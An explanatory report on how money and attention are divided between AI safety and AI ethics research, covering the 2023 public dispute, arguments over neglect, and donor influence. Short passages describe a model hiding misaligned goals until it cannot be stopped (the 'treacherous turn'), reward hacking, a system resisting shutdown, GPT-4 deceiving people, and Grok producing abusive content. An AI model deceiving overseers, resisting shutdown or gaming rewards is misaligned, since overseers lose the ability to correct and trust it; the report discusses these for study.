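# AI safety and AI ethics: how money and attention are divided, and whether either is neglected

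## The two fields and what it means to call one neglected

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research on the dangers of artificial intelligence. AI safety research aims to prevent catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI ethics research studies the harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. Much of it concerns present harms, which are harms from systems already in use, including abuses by the companies that build or deploy them. Campaigners, auditors, journalists and lawyers also work on present harms outside academic research, and this report calls their work "harms work".

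Roytburg and Miller (2025) observe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that researchers in both fields warn that too little goes into making AI harmless. The two fields disagree about which dangers should get the available resources first. Outsiders often miss this disagreement. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" were more or less synonymous. He then discovered that the two communities, in his words, "despise each other", which Häggström considers an exaggeration with some truth in it.

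### What each field studies

One problem in AI safety is that a system might behave well only while people are watching. Suppose a model's goals differ from the ones its developers intended, and it can predict that they would retrain it or switch it off if they noticed. Hiding the difference then serves its goals until nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this scenario the "treacherous turn". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks it is an increasingly difficult obstacle to testing the most advanced models.

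AI ethics studies harms such as wrongful arrests based on face recognition. Police run a photograph through the software, it returns the wrong person, and officers arrest that person because of the match. Researchers ask whether such errors affect some groups more than others, who should have checked the match, and whom the arrested person can hold to account. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the linguist Emily M. Bender list wrongful arrests first among existing dangers. They also list deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through the software that manages workers.

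The two fields also explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller describe safety researchers as looking for a badly specified objective inside the system, and ethics researchers as looking at the society around it, whose old inequities the system encodes and spreads. Safety researchers therefore seek technical guarantees, while ethics researchers seek regulation and want the people affected by the system to have a say in its design.

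Time is a poor way to tell the fields apart, although many writers have sorted them into "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. Häggström wants to drop the terms because many experts now expect the decisive advances in AI within years. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) add that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, so they are not short-term concerns. They also dislike the labels "safety" and "ethics", because discrimination is a matter of safety to someone jailed because of a biased policing tool, and protecting future generations is clearly an ethical question.

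Some definitions of AI safety are much broader than the one above. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) labels the narrow usage "The Catastrophic Conception" and argues against any sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms. That may well be the better way to organise research. But if AI safety covered every harm from AI, AI ethics would be a branch of it, and the dispute over resources would be within one field. The people in that dispute mostly use the narrow meaning.

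### Where the fields came from

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry behind AI safety to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that ever more efficient machines could come to dominate people. Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the worry its modern form, that machines more intelligent than humans pose an existential risk. Institutions followed, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019).

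In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* reported that its authors still knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

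Much of the AI safety community, and much of its philanthropic money, came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and work do the most good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how these ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions. The researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they left behind some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

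AI ethics has more academic roots. Bristow and colleagues trace it to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the discipline that examines how societies shape their technologies. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible harm that researchers could document. The paper dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s, so neither has a long head start as an organised body of research.

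The two fields publish in different places, though. AI ethics has had two peer-reviewed conferences of its own since 2018, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers from both fields for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. They had to gather recent safety papers from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. Counting only conference papers will therefore undercount AI safety.

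### Work that belongs to both

Some research could belong to either field. Interpretability research, for example, tries to work out from a model's internal workings why it produces the outputs it does. The same techniques can help safety researchers catch a model with hidden goals and help ethics researchers, who are more likely to speak of transparency, tell a rejected loan applicant the reason for the rejection.

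Auditing, in which outsiders examine a system and report on it, also serves both fields. An auditor can test a hiring tool for discrimination or a new model for dangerous abilities, and both jobs require access to the system and independence from its maker. Roytburg and Miller also pair accountability, an ethics theme, with scalable oversight, the safety problem of supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found transparency, reproducibility and weak governance among the core concerns of both literatures.

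This overlap makes it hard to count funding for each field separately. Different analysts can classify the same grant to an interpretability laboratory as AI safety or AI ethics, and a donor's label may describe the motive for the grant better than the work it pays for.

### How the dispute became public in 2023

The tensions were already several years old when two statements from the safety side brought them into the newspapers in the spring of 2023. The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wanted new regulators, independent auditing, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding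 for technical safety research. The letter has since collected 31,810 signatures.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, in its support. In a reply that the DAIR Institute (2023) published on 31 March, the four endorsed a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to nearly everything else. They wrote that the letter dealt with none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to talk of "powerful digital minds", which they said shifts responsibility from the builders to the product. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active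 harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of comparable scale. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the pioneering researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) put the total at more than 350. The Columbia Journalism Review explained that the statement was deliberately short because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. In the press release, though not in the statement, the centre also called it crucial to address the harm that AI already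 does.

Critics replied within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that industry leaders who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be shutting down their data centres. In June, Nature published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that doomsday talk helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, and that it lets executives and technologists crowd other people out of the conversation. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that people can worry about two things at once. They added that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Neither was a neutral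 party, since Price had been academic director of the Cambridge centre for existential risk and Connelly was its director at the time.

Häggström, who writes from the safety side, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet. His impression of the literature was that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, while safety researchers mostly resented being told to stop. Bristow and colleagues record the opposite grievance, that some safety advocates had dismissed algorithmic harms as "pet issues" and that some people who raised those harms had suffered in their careers. The argument was continuing in May 2026, when Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings to humanity distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour, as reported in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

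### Three meanings of "neglected"

People who call a cause neglected may mean that it has few resources in absolute terms, such as a small budget or a handful of staff. They may mean that it has few resources relative to the size and likelihood of the harm at stake. Or they may mean that an additional dollar or researcher would do an unusual amount of good there.

Suppose a town below an old dam employs one part-time engineer to watch the dam and forty people to mend the roads. In absolute terms, the dam is plainly neglected. Whether it is neglected relative to the stakes depends on the chance of a collapse. One part-time engineer is probably enough if that chance is one in a hundred million each year, but far from enough if it is one in a hundred. Now suppose the chance is one in a hundred, but the engineer has already installed every useful gauge, and the only remaining remedy is a new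 dam, which the council has no power to build. A second engineer would have nothing to do, so the dam is neglected in absolute terms and relative to its stakes, but not relative to what more staff could achieve.

The roads are the reverse case. They have forty workers, so nobody would call them neglected by staff count. But if somebody gets hurt every month at a junction because it lacks a cheap stop sign, a small extra sum would do more good there than at the dam.

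Counting people and budgets can show whether AI safety or AI ethics is small, but not whether either is too small for its stakes, because the two sides disagree about the stakes. Bristow and colleagues write that safety researchers generally think AI systems beyond human control will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers generally think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, and they regard this as one of the root differences between the fields. Someone who puts the chance near zero can accept every figure about the size of AI safety and still deny that it is too small. People also disagree about the stakes of present harms, since they differ on how much extra weight to give harms to people who are already badly off.

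It is even harder to judge what more resources could achieve. Häggström, who is sympathetic to the field, says that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for giving advanced AI the right goals. That might mean that extra money would achieve little, or that funding new ideas would be very valuable. On the ethics side, Roytburg and Miller report engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model. The complaint applies less to harms work, where extra money may pay for a lawyer or an audit rather than a change to the model.

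### Which resources are in dispute

Whether a field is neglected depends as much on which resource is being counted as on what "neglected" means. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list public attention, public informedness, preparedness and funding as the scarce goods the fields struggle over. In practice, most complaints are about money, researchers, press attention and lawmakers' time.

Money, researchers, press attention and lawmakers' time behave differently. Grants and budgets leave a record of money, and donors can increase the supply by giving more. Researchers take years to train, which is why some in AI ethics mind that AI safety recruits students so well. Press attention can grow within a week, as it did in 2023, and fade as quickly. Lawmakers' time is nearly fixed because a legislature can pass only so many bills in a session. A cause can have plenty of one resource and hardly any of another,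 and how much one field's gain takes from the other can differ among the four.

The claim examined here is that abuses by companies are widely acknowledged and so not neglected, whereas speculative risks from advanced AI receive too little money given what is at stake. Advocates of the main rival view answer that present harms are the ones that are underfunded. They argue that public knowledge of an abuse does not by itself fund research or bring a remedy, while speculative risks have rich donors and influential supporters.

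The claim switches measures partway through. "Widely acknowledged" describes attention, while "too little money" describes funding relative to stakes. An abuse can be widely reported while almost nobody is paid to work on it, so "acknowledged" implies "not neglected" only if attention leads to funding or remedies. AI ethics also covers more than company abuses. In the wrongful arrest, for example, it was the police who used the software. The rival view is also incomplete, since a shortage of money for present harms would not show that AI safety has enough.

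## The case that speculative risks are underfunded and company abuses are not neglected

People who think AI safety should get the next dollar usually start from a general rule about doing good. Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, advises people to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve the most there. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation within effective altruism. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem can pick its most important tasks, leaving less important ones for those who come later.

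80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* applies the same rule outside AI. It places climate change below engineered pandemics, partly because climate change is "already widely acknowledged as a major problem". It cites philanthropic spending of about $6–10 billion a year on climate change and total climate finance of about $1.6 trillion, against about $1 billion of philanthropy for preventing pandemics. Climate change therefore has both wide acknowledgement and substantial funding. People who say that present harms from AI are not neglected assume that the same is true of those harms.

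### The argument in four premises

Put together from its holders' own words, the argument runs as follows:

1. Present harms are easy to see, so other people are already dealing with them. Stephen McAleese, who has written about AI safety funding, considers work on unemployment, bias, fairness and misinformation highly valuable. But because these issues are "generally more visible and near-term", he expects them to be "relatively less neglected" than existential risk.
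2. Many of the people with most to lose from a catastrophe cannot speak up for themselves. Future generations "can’t vote or buy things, which means our system neglects them", according to 80,000 Hours.
3. The stakes are far larger. McAleese believes that existential risk "greatly outweighs the importance of other possible effects of AI".
4. More work would reduce the danger. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* calls work on the challenges of advanced AI "tractable but neglected", so that each additional person can make a bigger difference.

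If all four are true, the next dollar or researcher should go to AI safety.

The claim that company abuses are not neglected goes further than McAleese does. AI can cause unemployment and misinformation without any company breaking a rule, and his list does not mention wage theft or the misuse of personal data. 80,000 Hours says that AI is the key thing to focus on, "though not the risks people most often discuss", which is a remark about attention. Reaching the conclusion about company abuses requires assuming that what McAleese expects of visible issues in general is also true of corporate misconduct. That may be so, but companies have reasons to hide misconduct that do not apply to unemployment.

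### Harms with victims and risks without them

Wrongful arrests are good evidence that the harms AI already causes get attention. In 2023 Rolling Stone India reported that police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after a false face-recognition match. They held her for 11 hours, and she sued after the charges were dropped. Detroit was then facing three lawsuits over such arrests. Each case had a named victim and a defendant, so reporters could write about it and lawyers could take it to court.

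Regulators had also noticed present harms. In the 2023 Democracy Now! broadcast *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discriminatory AI, listed what the US government had done so far. The White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the president had issued an executive order that covered algorithmic discrimination, and the federal standards institute had written a framework for managing AI risks. Three agencies responsible for consumers, employment and finance had also made public statements.

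Petty did not think this made the problem well resourced. She complained that AI companies had closed their ethics departments and dismissed people who gave warnings. Her list therefore supports the claim that present harms draw official attention, but it is weak evidence about funding.

A takeover by AI has no victims yet, so nobody can sue over it or tell reporters about surviving it. 80,000 Hours adds that the people with most influence over AI have little incentive to prevent one. Companies want to make money and are under pressure to develop the technology quickly, without fully accounting for the risks they impose on others. Politicians have to think about public opinion and the next election. In March 2026, Geoffrey Hinton similarly complained that the companies are focused on short-term profits (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*).

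Catastrophic risks have some constituency. The heads of the leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction, although Häggström writes that they give "at least lip service" to AI safety while racing ahead. Everyone alive today would be a victim of extinction, and most adults can vote. But no particular group has a stronger reason than everyone else to organise against it. A wrongly arrested person does have a stronger reason to organise against what harmed her, although she may have no money to do so.

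### What Tegmark and Hinton said

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, has put the premise about stakes most bluntly. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he compared superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, to an approaching asteroid, and wrote that if superintelligence causes human extinction in the coming decades, "all other risks will stop mattering". He repeated the point on Democracy Now! a few weeks later, saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

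Both times, he also asked for more work on present harms. In his essay, he supports more focus on bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, mass surveillance and several other harms. On the broadcast, he said that choosing between the two kinds of risk would be like giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention.

Tegmark's remark cannot settle how to divide a budget, because extinction would end every other problem no matter how unlikely it was. That is as true of a real asteroid as of AI.

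In 2023, a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about Timnit Gebru, whose 2020 departure from Google followed a dispute over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. He said her ideas were not "as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Fast Company Middle East later described this to Meredith Whittaker, another critic of the industry, as downplaying Gebru's concerns.

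When a reporter asked Hinton whether he stood by the remark, he called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", according to Rolling Stone India. In the same sentence he said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and the writer Émile Torres of cutting that clause when they quoted Hinton. Without it, Hinton seems to be dismissing present harms, when he was only ranking them lower. At another event, which InnovationLeader reported, he put bias and discrimination first in a list of six concerns about AI.

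In remarks that Fortune (2023) collected, Hinton also said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, though he did not want to devalue climate change. He thought the remedy for climate change was obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". His view of AI's urgency supports the premise about stakes, but his uncertainty about the remedy counts against the premise that more work would reduce the danger, as does the lack of a convincing plan, which Häggström concedes.

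In these remarks both men rank the dangers by severity, but neither asks anyone to move money from AI ethics to AI safety. Their ranking supports advice about funding only when combined with the premises about neglect and tractability.

### Which premises need longtermism

Longtermism is the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. 80,000 Hours illustrates this by comparing two hypothetical nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, and one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but far worse if future people count too, because it also prevents them from existing. If humanity had another 100 million years on Earth, with one generation per century, there would be a million future generations.

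This reasoning explains why longtermists give extinction so much more weight than disasters that kill most people, though ranking extinction above biased hiring software does not require it. Even counting only people alive today, killing all eight billion would be worse than almost any present harm, so a small but real chance of it could justify a lot of spending. The probability matters much more on this view, though. A longtermist can argue that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction deserves attention because the future is so large, but at those odds someone who counts only the living will probably find better uses for the money.

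The case for funding safety now also depends on when dangerous AI might arrive. If it is eighty years away, most people alive today will have died of something else by then, so someone who counts only them has little reason to fund safety work now. If it may arrive within ten years, almost everyone alive today is at risk. Tegmark takes the second view, calling superintelligence "more short-term than e.g. climate change and most people’s retirement planning".

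McAleese acknowledges that his judgement about the stakes depends partly on longtermism. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become less keen to use it in public. He finds it "unnecessarily roundabout" to talk about people living millions of years from now when readers and their families may be killed within years, and he fears that doing so makes the danger sound less urgent than it is.

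The premise about visibility does not depend on longtermism, since it concerns only how much help present harms already receive. The premise about constituency partly depends on it, because future people's lack of a vote is a reason for spending only if their interests count. The incentives of companies and politicians would be a problem either way. Longtermists and their critics can use the same methods to investigate whether more work reduces the danger, since that is a factual question.

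### Are the risks too speculative to fund?

Many critics reject the premise about stakes because they do not believe AI will cause a catastrophe. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Häggström quotes Whittaker calling the idea "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and agrees that if she were right, there would be a strong case for spending the money elsewhere.

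He replies that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and it would be strange if that process had happened to find the best possible mind. So it should be possible to build a machine much better than people at the things needed to take over the world. Such a machine may come soon. The most respected forecast of 2020 had a median date three decades away, and by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

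He then turns to what such a machine would do. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a very clever system need not care about human welfare. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal. For instance, a system can rarely achieve anything once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off, whatever its goal. More resources are nearly always useful too. A system with the wrong final goal could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them.

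Each step can be challenged. Häggström replies to two philosophers who argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that killing people is wrong. He says they confuse facts with values, because a system could know what people consider wrong and still not care. He admits that nobody has proved the conclusion as one proves a theorem, but he thinks the literature supports it well enough that it would be foolish to ignore.

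He also answers the comparison with science fiction by pointing out that a moon landing in 1969 would have seemed outlandish to someone in 1920, as GPT-4 would have to someone in 2017. These examples show that a scenario can sound absurd and still come true, but they give no reason to think that this one will, since much of science fiction has never happened.

Surveys give a rough idea of how seriously specialists take the danger. 80,000 Hours cites Katja Grace's survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. Between a third and a half put the chance at 10% or more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, gave 0.38%.

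These numbers are opinions, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. AI researchers may exaggerate the importance of their own subject, and superforecasters earned their reputation on different kinds of questions. But even a 0.38% risk is not negligible, because it amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus on these risks, as there is on climate change, and that many credible people think the risks are lower. It still considers dismissing them reckless.

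There is also some direct evidence from how models behave. Häggström points to two much-discussed cases in which GPT-4 showed signs of being able to deceive and manipulate people, although he calls them isolated and relatively harmless. 80,000 Hours describes an incident in July 2025, after engineers at Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok praised Hitler, which nobody at the company had wanted, and over the next 16 hours it produced sexual assault fantasies about several public figures. Developers cannot write a model's behaviour line by line as they can with ordinary software, and can only adjust it in training and observe the results.

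Cases like these make the argument that systems can do things their makers did not intend less speculative, but they provide much less evidence that a system could take over the world. Grok also makes the two kinds of harm harder to separate, because it was a company's product harming real people in public.

Another objection is that the danger may be real but doesn't need its own budget. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this argument from remarks in the press. On this view, AI becomes dangerous through familiar human failings such as carelessness, selfishness and poor regulation. Society already has good reasons to correct these failings, and doing so would also reduce the risk of extinction, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

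They reply that researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings are dangerous. They add that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent system, whereas with most technologies people can learn from their mistakes. This is a good case for funding some research on the worst outcomes, but it does not establish how much. A donor who accepts it could still put most of the money into better regulation and oversight, which would also help against present harms.

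### Does the argument suit AI companies?

Other critics are suspicious of who benefits. Research on machines that do not exist yet does not reduce this year's profits, whereas a lawsuit over wages or an audit of a hiring tool can cost a company money at once. A donor who made a fortune in technology could sincerely believe the argument about stakes and still use it to support such research and avoid supporting the lawsuits and audits. In Rolling Stone India, Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, attacks the idea that only the people building a dangerous technology have the skill to deal with it. The same article says that the people warning of doom stand to make a fortune from AI, and that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law.

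Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction is such a convenient strategy for AI companies. Tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products, and a company that tells the public its product may kill everyone invites regulation. They also mention a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to dwell on those risks would have little reason to do that. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the reply comes partly from an organisation the charge is aimed at.

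Their best example comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. The six-month halt in training that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would also have been costly for the industry.

How much the charge applies therefore depends on what a donor funds. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably helps a company sell them, so the company can welcome the grant. It has less reason to welcome a campaign for legal liability or a ban on larger models, although both can count as AI safety. Both fields also depend on the industry, since according to Tegmark most AI researchers, in safety and in ethics, get money from big technology companies, either directly or through non-profits that technology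 philanthropists fund.

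## The case that present harms are the underfunded side

In her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argues that ranking extinction above present harms already shifts resources and lawmakers' attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. She points out that a system can kill someone without being superintelligent. She calls the people AI harms "excoded". Hospital software may leave someone without care, for example, or a hiring program may reject an application before anybody reads it.

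Other critics try to explain why resources might go to the wrong place. They argue that a few very rich donors, many with ties to AI companies, fund AI safety, including the fellowships, institutes and advisers that tell governments which risks matter. They also say that the people AI harms today have little power to compete for attention, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from what the companies are doing to them. At its strongest, this account undermines the argument that safety gets too little money given what is at stake. If donors pay the people who estimate the stakes, a high estimate is weaker evidence that donors should give more.

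### Who pays for AI safety

Much of the field's philanthropic money has come from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna set up. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) record in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 to prepare for machines that surpass people. Elon Musk, who now runs xAI, gave $10 million for research on the long-term risks of AI. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt.

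AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, objects to this pattern in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Their main figure, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research, comes from a 2023 forum post.

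The OpenAI grant ties the donors to an AI company, but it is poor evidence that they expected a profit, since OpenAI was a non-profit at the time. But *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* notes that some people in the field hoped to make AI safer by helping leading laboratories build more capable systems. A donor with that strategy has a reason to want a laboratory to succeed, even without owning any of it.

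Such a donor may be sincere. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) define a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgement about a primary one. They note that some of these conflicts work subconsciously, so good intentions do not protect against them.

The usual reply is that a donor's motive does not settle whether a risk is real. Fire is a real danger even if an insurer pays for fire research only to save money. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a risk because of who pays to study it, but a less effective answer to complaints about how funding is divided. If the insurer paid for all the research on a town's dangers, people would learn a lot about fires and perhaps nothing about the insurer's habit of refusing claims.

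Open Philanthropy's other grants make simple self-interest less likely. In 2018, according to Taillandier and colleagues, it recommended more than $170 million for causes including criminal justice reform, animal welfare, AI and pandemics. A technology investor has little to gain from criminal justice reform. But a donor who gives generously to every other cause can still fail to see problems in the industry that made their fortune.

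Some safety funders also refuse money from AI companies. This stops a company from using grants to influence them, but it does not address personal fortunes. A foundation that holds technology shares can still grow richer when those companies sell more AI. Both facts limit the claim but do not refute it. Disclosure would help outsiders judge how much the conflict matters. *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within effective altruism, asked the movement to make its funding decisions transparent and give ordinary members more control over the money.

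### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that AI safety and the AI companies share beliefs as well as money. In 2023 they named these beliefs TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL* page. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and several of the other movements look forward to machines that surpass people or a civilisation that spreads into space. The full paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday.

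Profit is enough to explain what most companies do, but Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that it explains half or less of what the leading AI companies do. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 hoping to make money. But two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had spent years around these movements and started the company because they expected superintelligence to be the great turning point in history. Torres says OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of similar ideas.

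People who hold these beliefs expect superintelligence to bring utopia if it has the right values, and to kill everyone by default if it does not. For them, building it and making it safe are two parts of one project. On this account, AI safety is a poor outside check on AI companies, and a donor who funds it may be supporting the movement that started the race to build superintelligence.

Torres also objects to the movement's utopia, doubting that most people would want it or have a place in it. Writers in the movement count a permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives. Gebru and Torres trace the underlying idea of intelligence to eugenics. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) accepts that history as one reason why racism falls outside the field's concerns.

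The thesis does not describe everyone in the industry. Torres, who worked in the movement for ten years, much of that time on AI safety, says many employees of these companies reject the beliefs or have never noticed how close they themselves are to those beliefs.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs it covers as loosely connected. Interviews with effective altruists by Taillandier and colleagues are evidence of that looseness. Interviewees disagreed about whether AI should come before global poverty, and a researcher at Open Philanthropy said the leadership's interest in existential risk perhaps felt "out of touch" to the rest of the movement.

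The history of an idea also cannot show that the idea is false. Torres's objection to the utopia is a serious problem for someone who wants to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of a vast future in space. It does not apply to someone who worries that AI will kill the people alive today, since that worry requires no view about utopia. The remaining claim, that safety researchers and laboratory founders came from the same circles, is a good reason to want independent checks on both, but it does little to settle how much money either field should have.

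### What the money pays for

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how AI safety recruits people and spreads its ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time on the community's forums. Other members go into universities and policy organisations. A politician may then hear the same warning from a company, a professor and a think tank, and mistake it for three independent opinions when all three got it from the same community.

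Grants can extend this influence to people who do not share the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that the FTX Future Fund paid for some professors to take a term off teaching, and that the professors considered it an ordinary grant. Researchers with tobacco money have to disclose it, but Ahmed said that in AI safety, she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a link to effective altruism.

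Open Philanthropy's change of mind about AI shows how a donor can help create experts. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who later led the organisation, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, partly because few people with relevant knowledge endorsed its mission. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had reversed its position. Taillandier and colleagues describe the investigation behind this reversal as informal talks with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. Open Philanthropy then used its grants to build such a field.

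Effective altruists have also changed the meaning of "neglected". Global-health specialists use the term "neglected tropical diseases" for illnesses that attract less money than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted those three as neglected too, because they were also short of money compared with other diseases. By his standard, a problem as well known as malaria can still be neglected.

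The money also reaches governments. According to Loi and colleagues, an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser, Max Katz, with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, though he gave no source for the figure. A reporter in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described a "small army" of effective altruists dominating the debate in Washington.

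Access does not prove control, however. The Senate case shows that a fellow was in the right office at the right time, but not that he changed the senator's mind or helped him get the job. The critics also had some access. Hendrix believed that Janet Haven of Data & Society had attended one of the Senate's AI forums, the series in which the majority leader asked participants to estimate the probability of doom.

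Some estimates of the danger came from people the donors didn't pay. Katja Grace's survey went to AI researchers in general, which weakens the suspicion that donors simply bought the estimate. But it doesn't remove that suspicion, because the respondents could have picked up the idea from a debate that donors helped fund.

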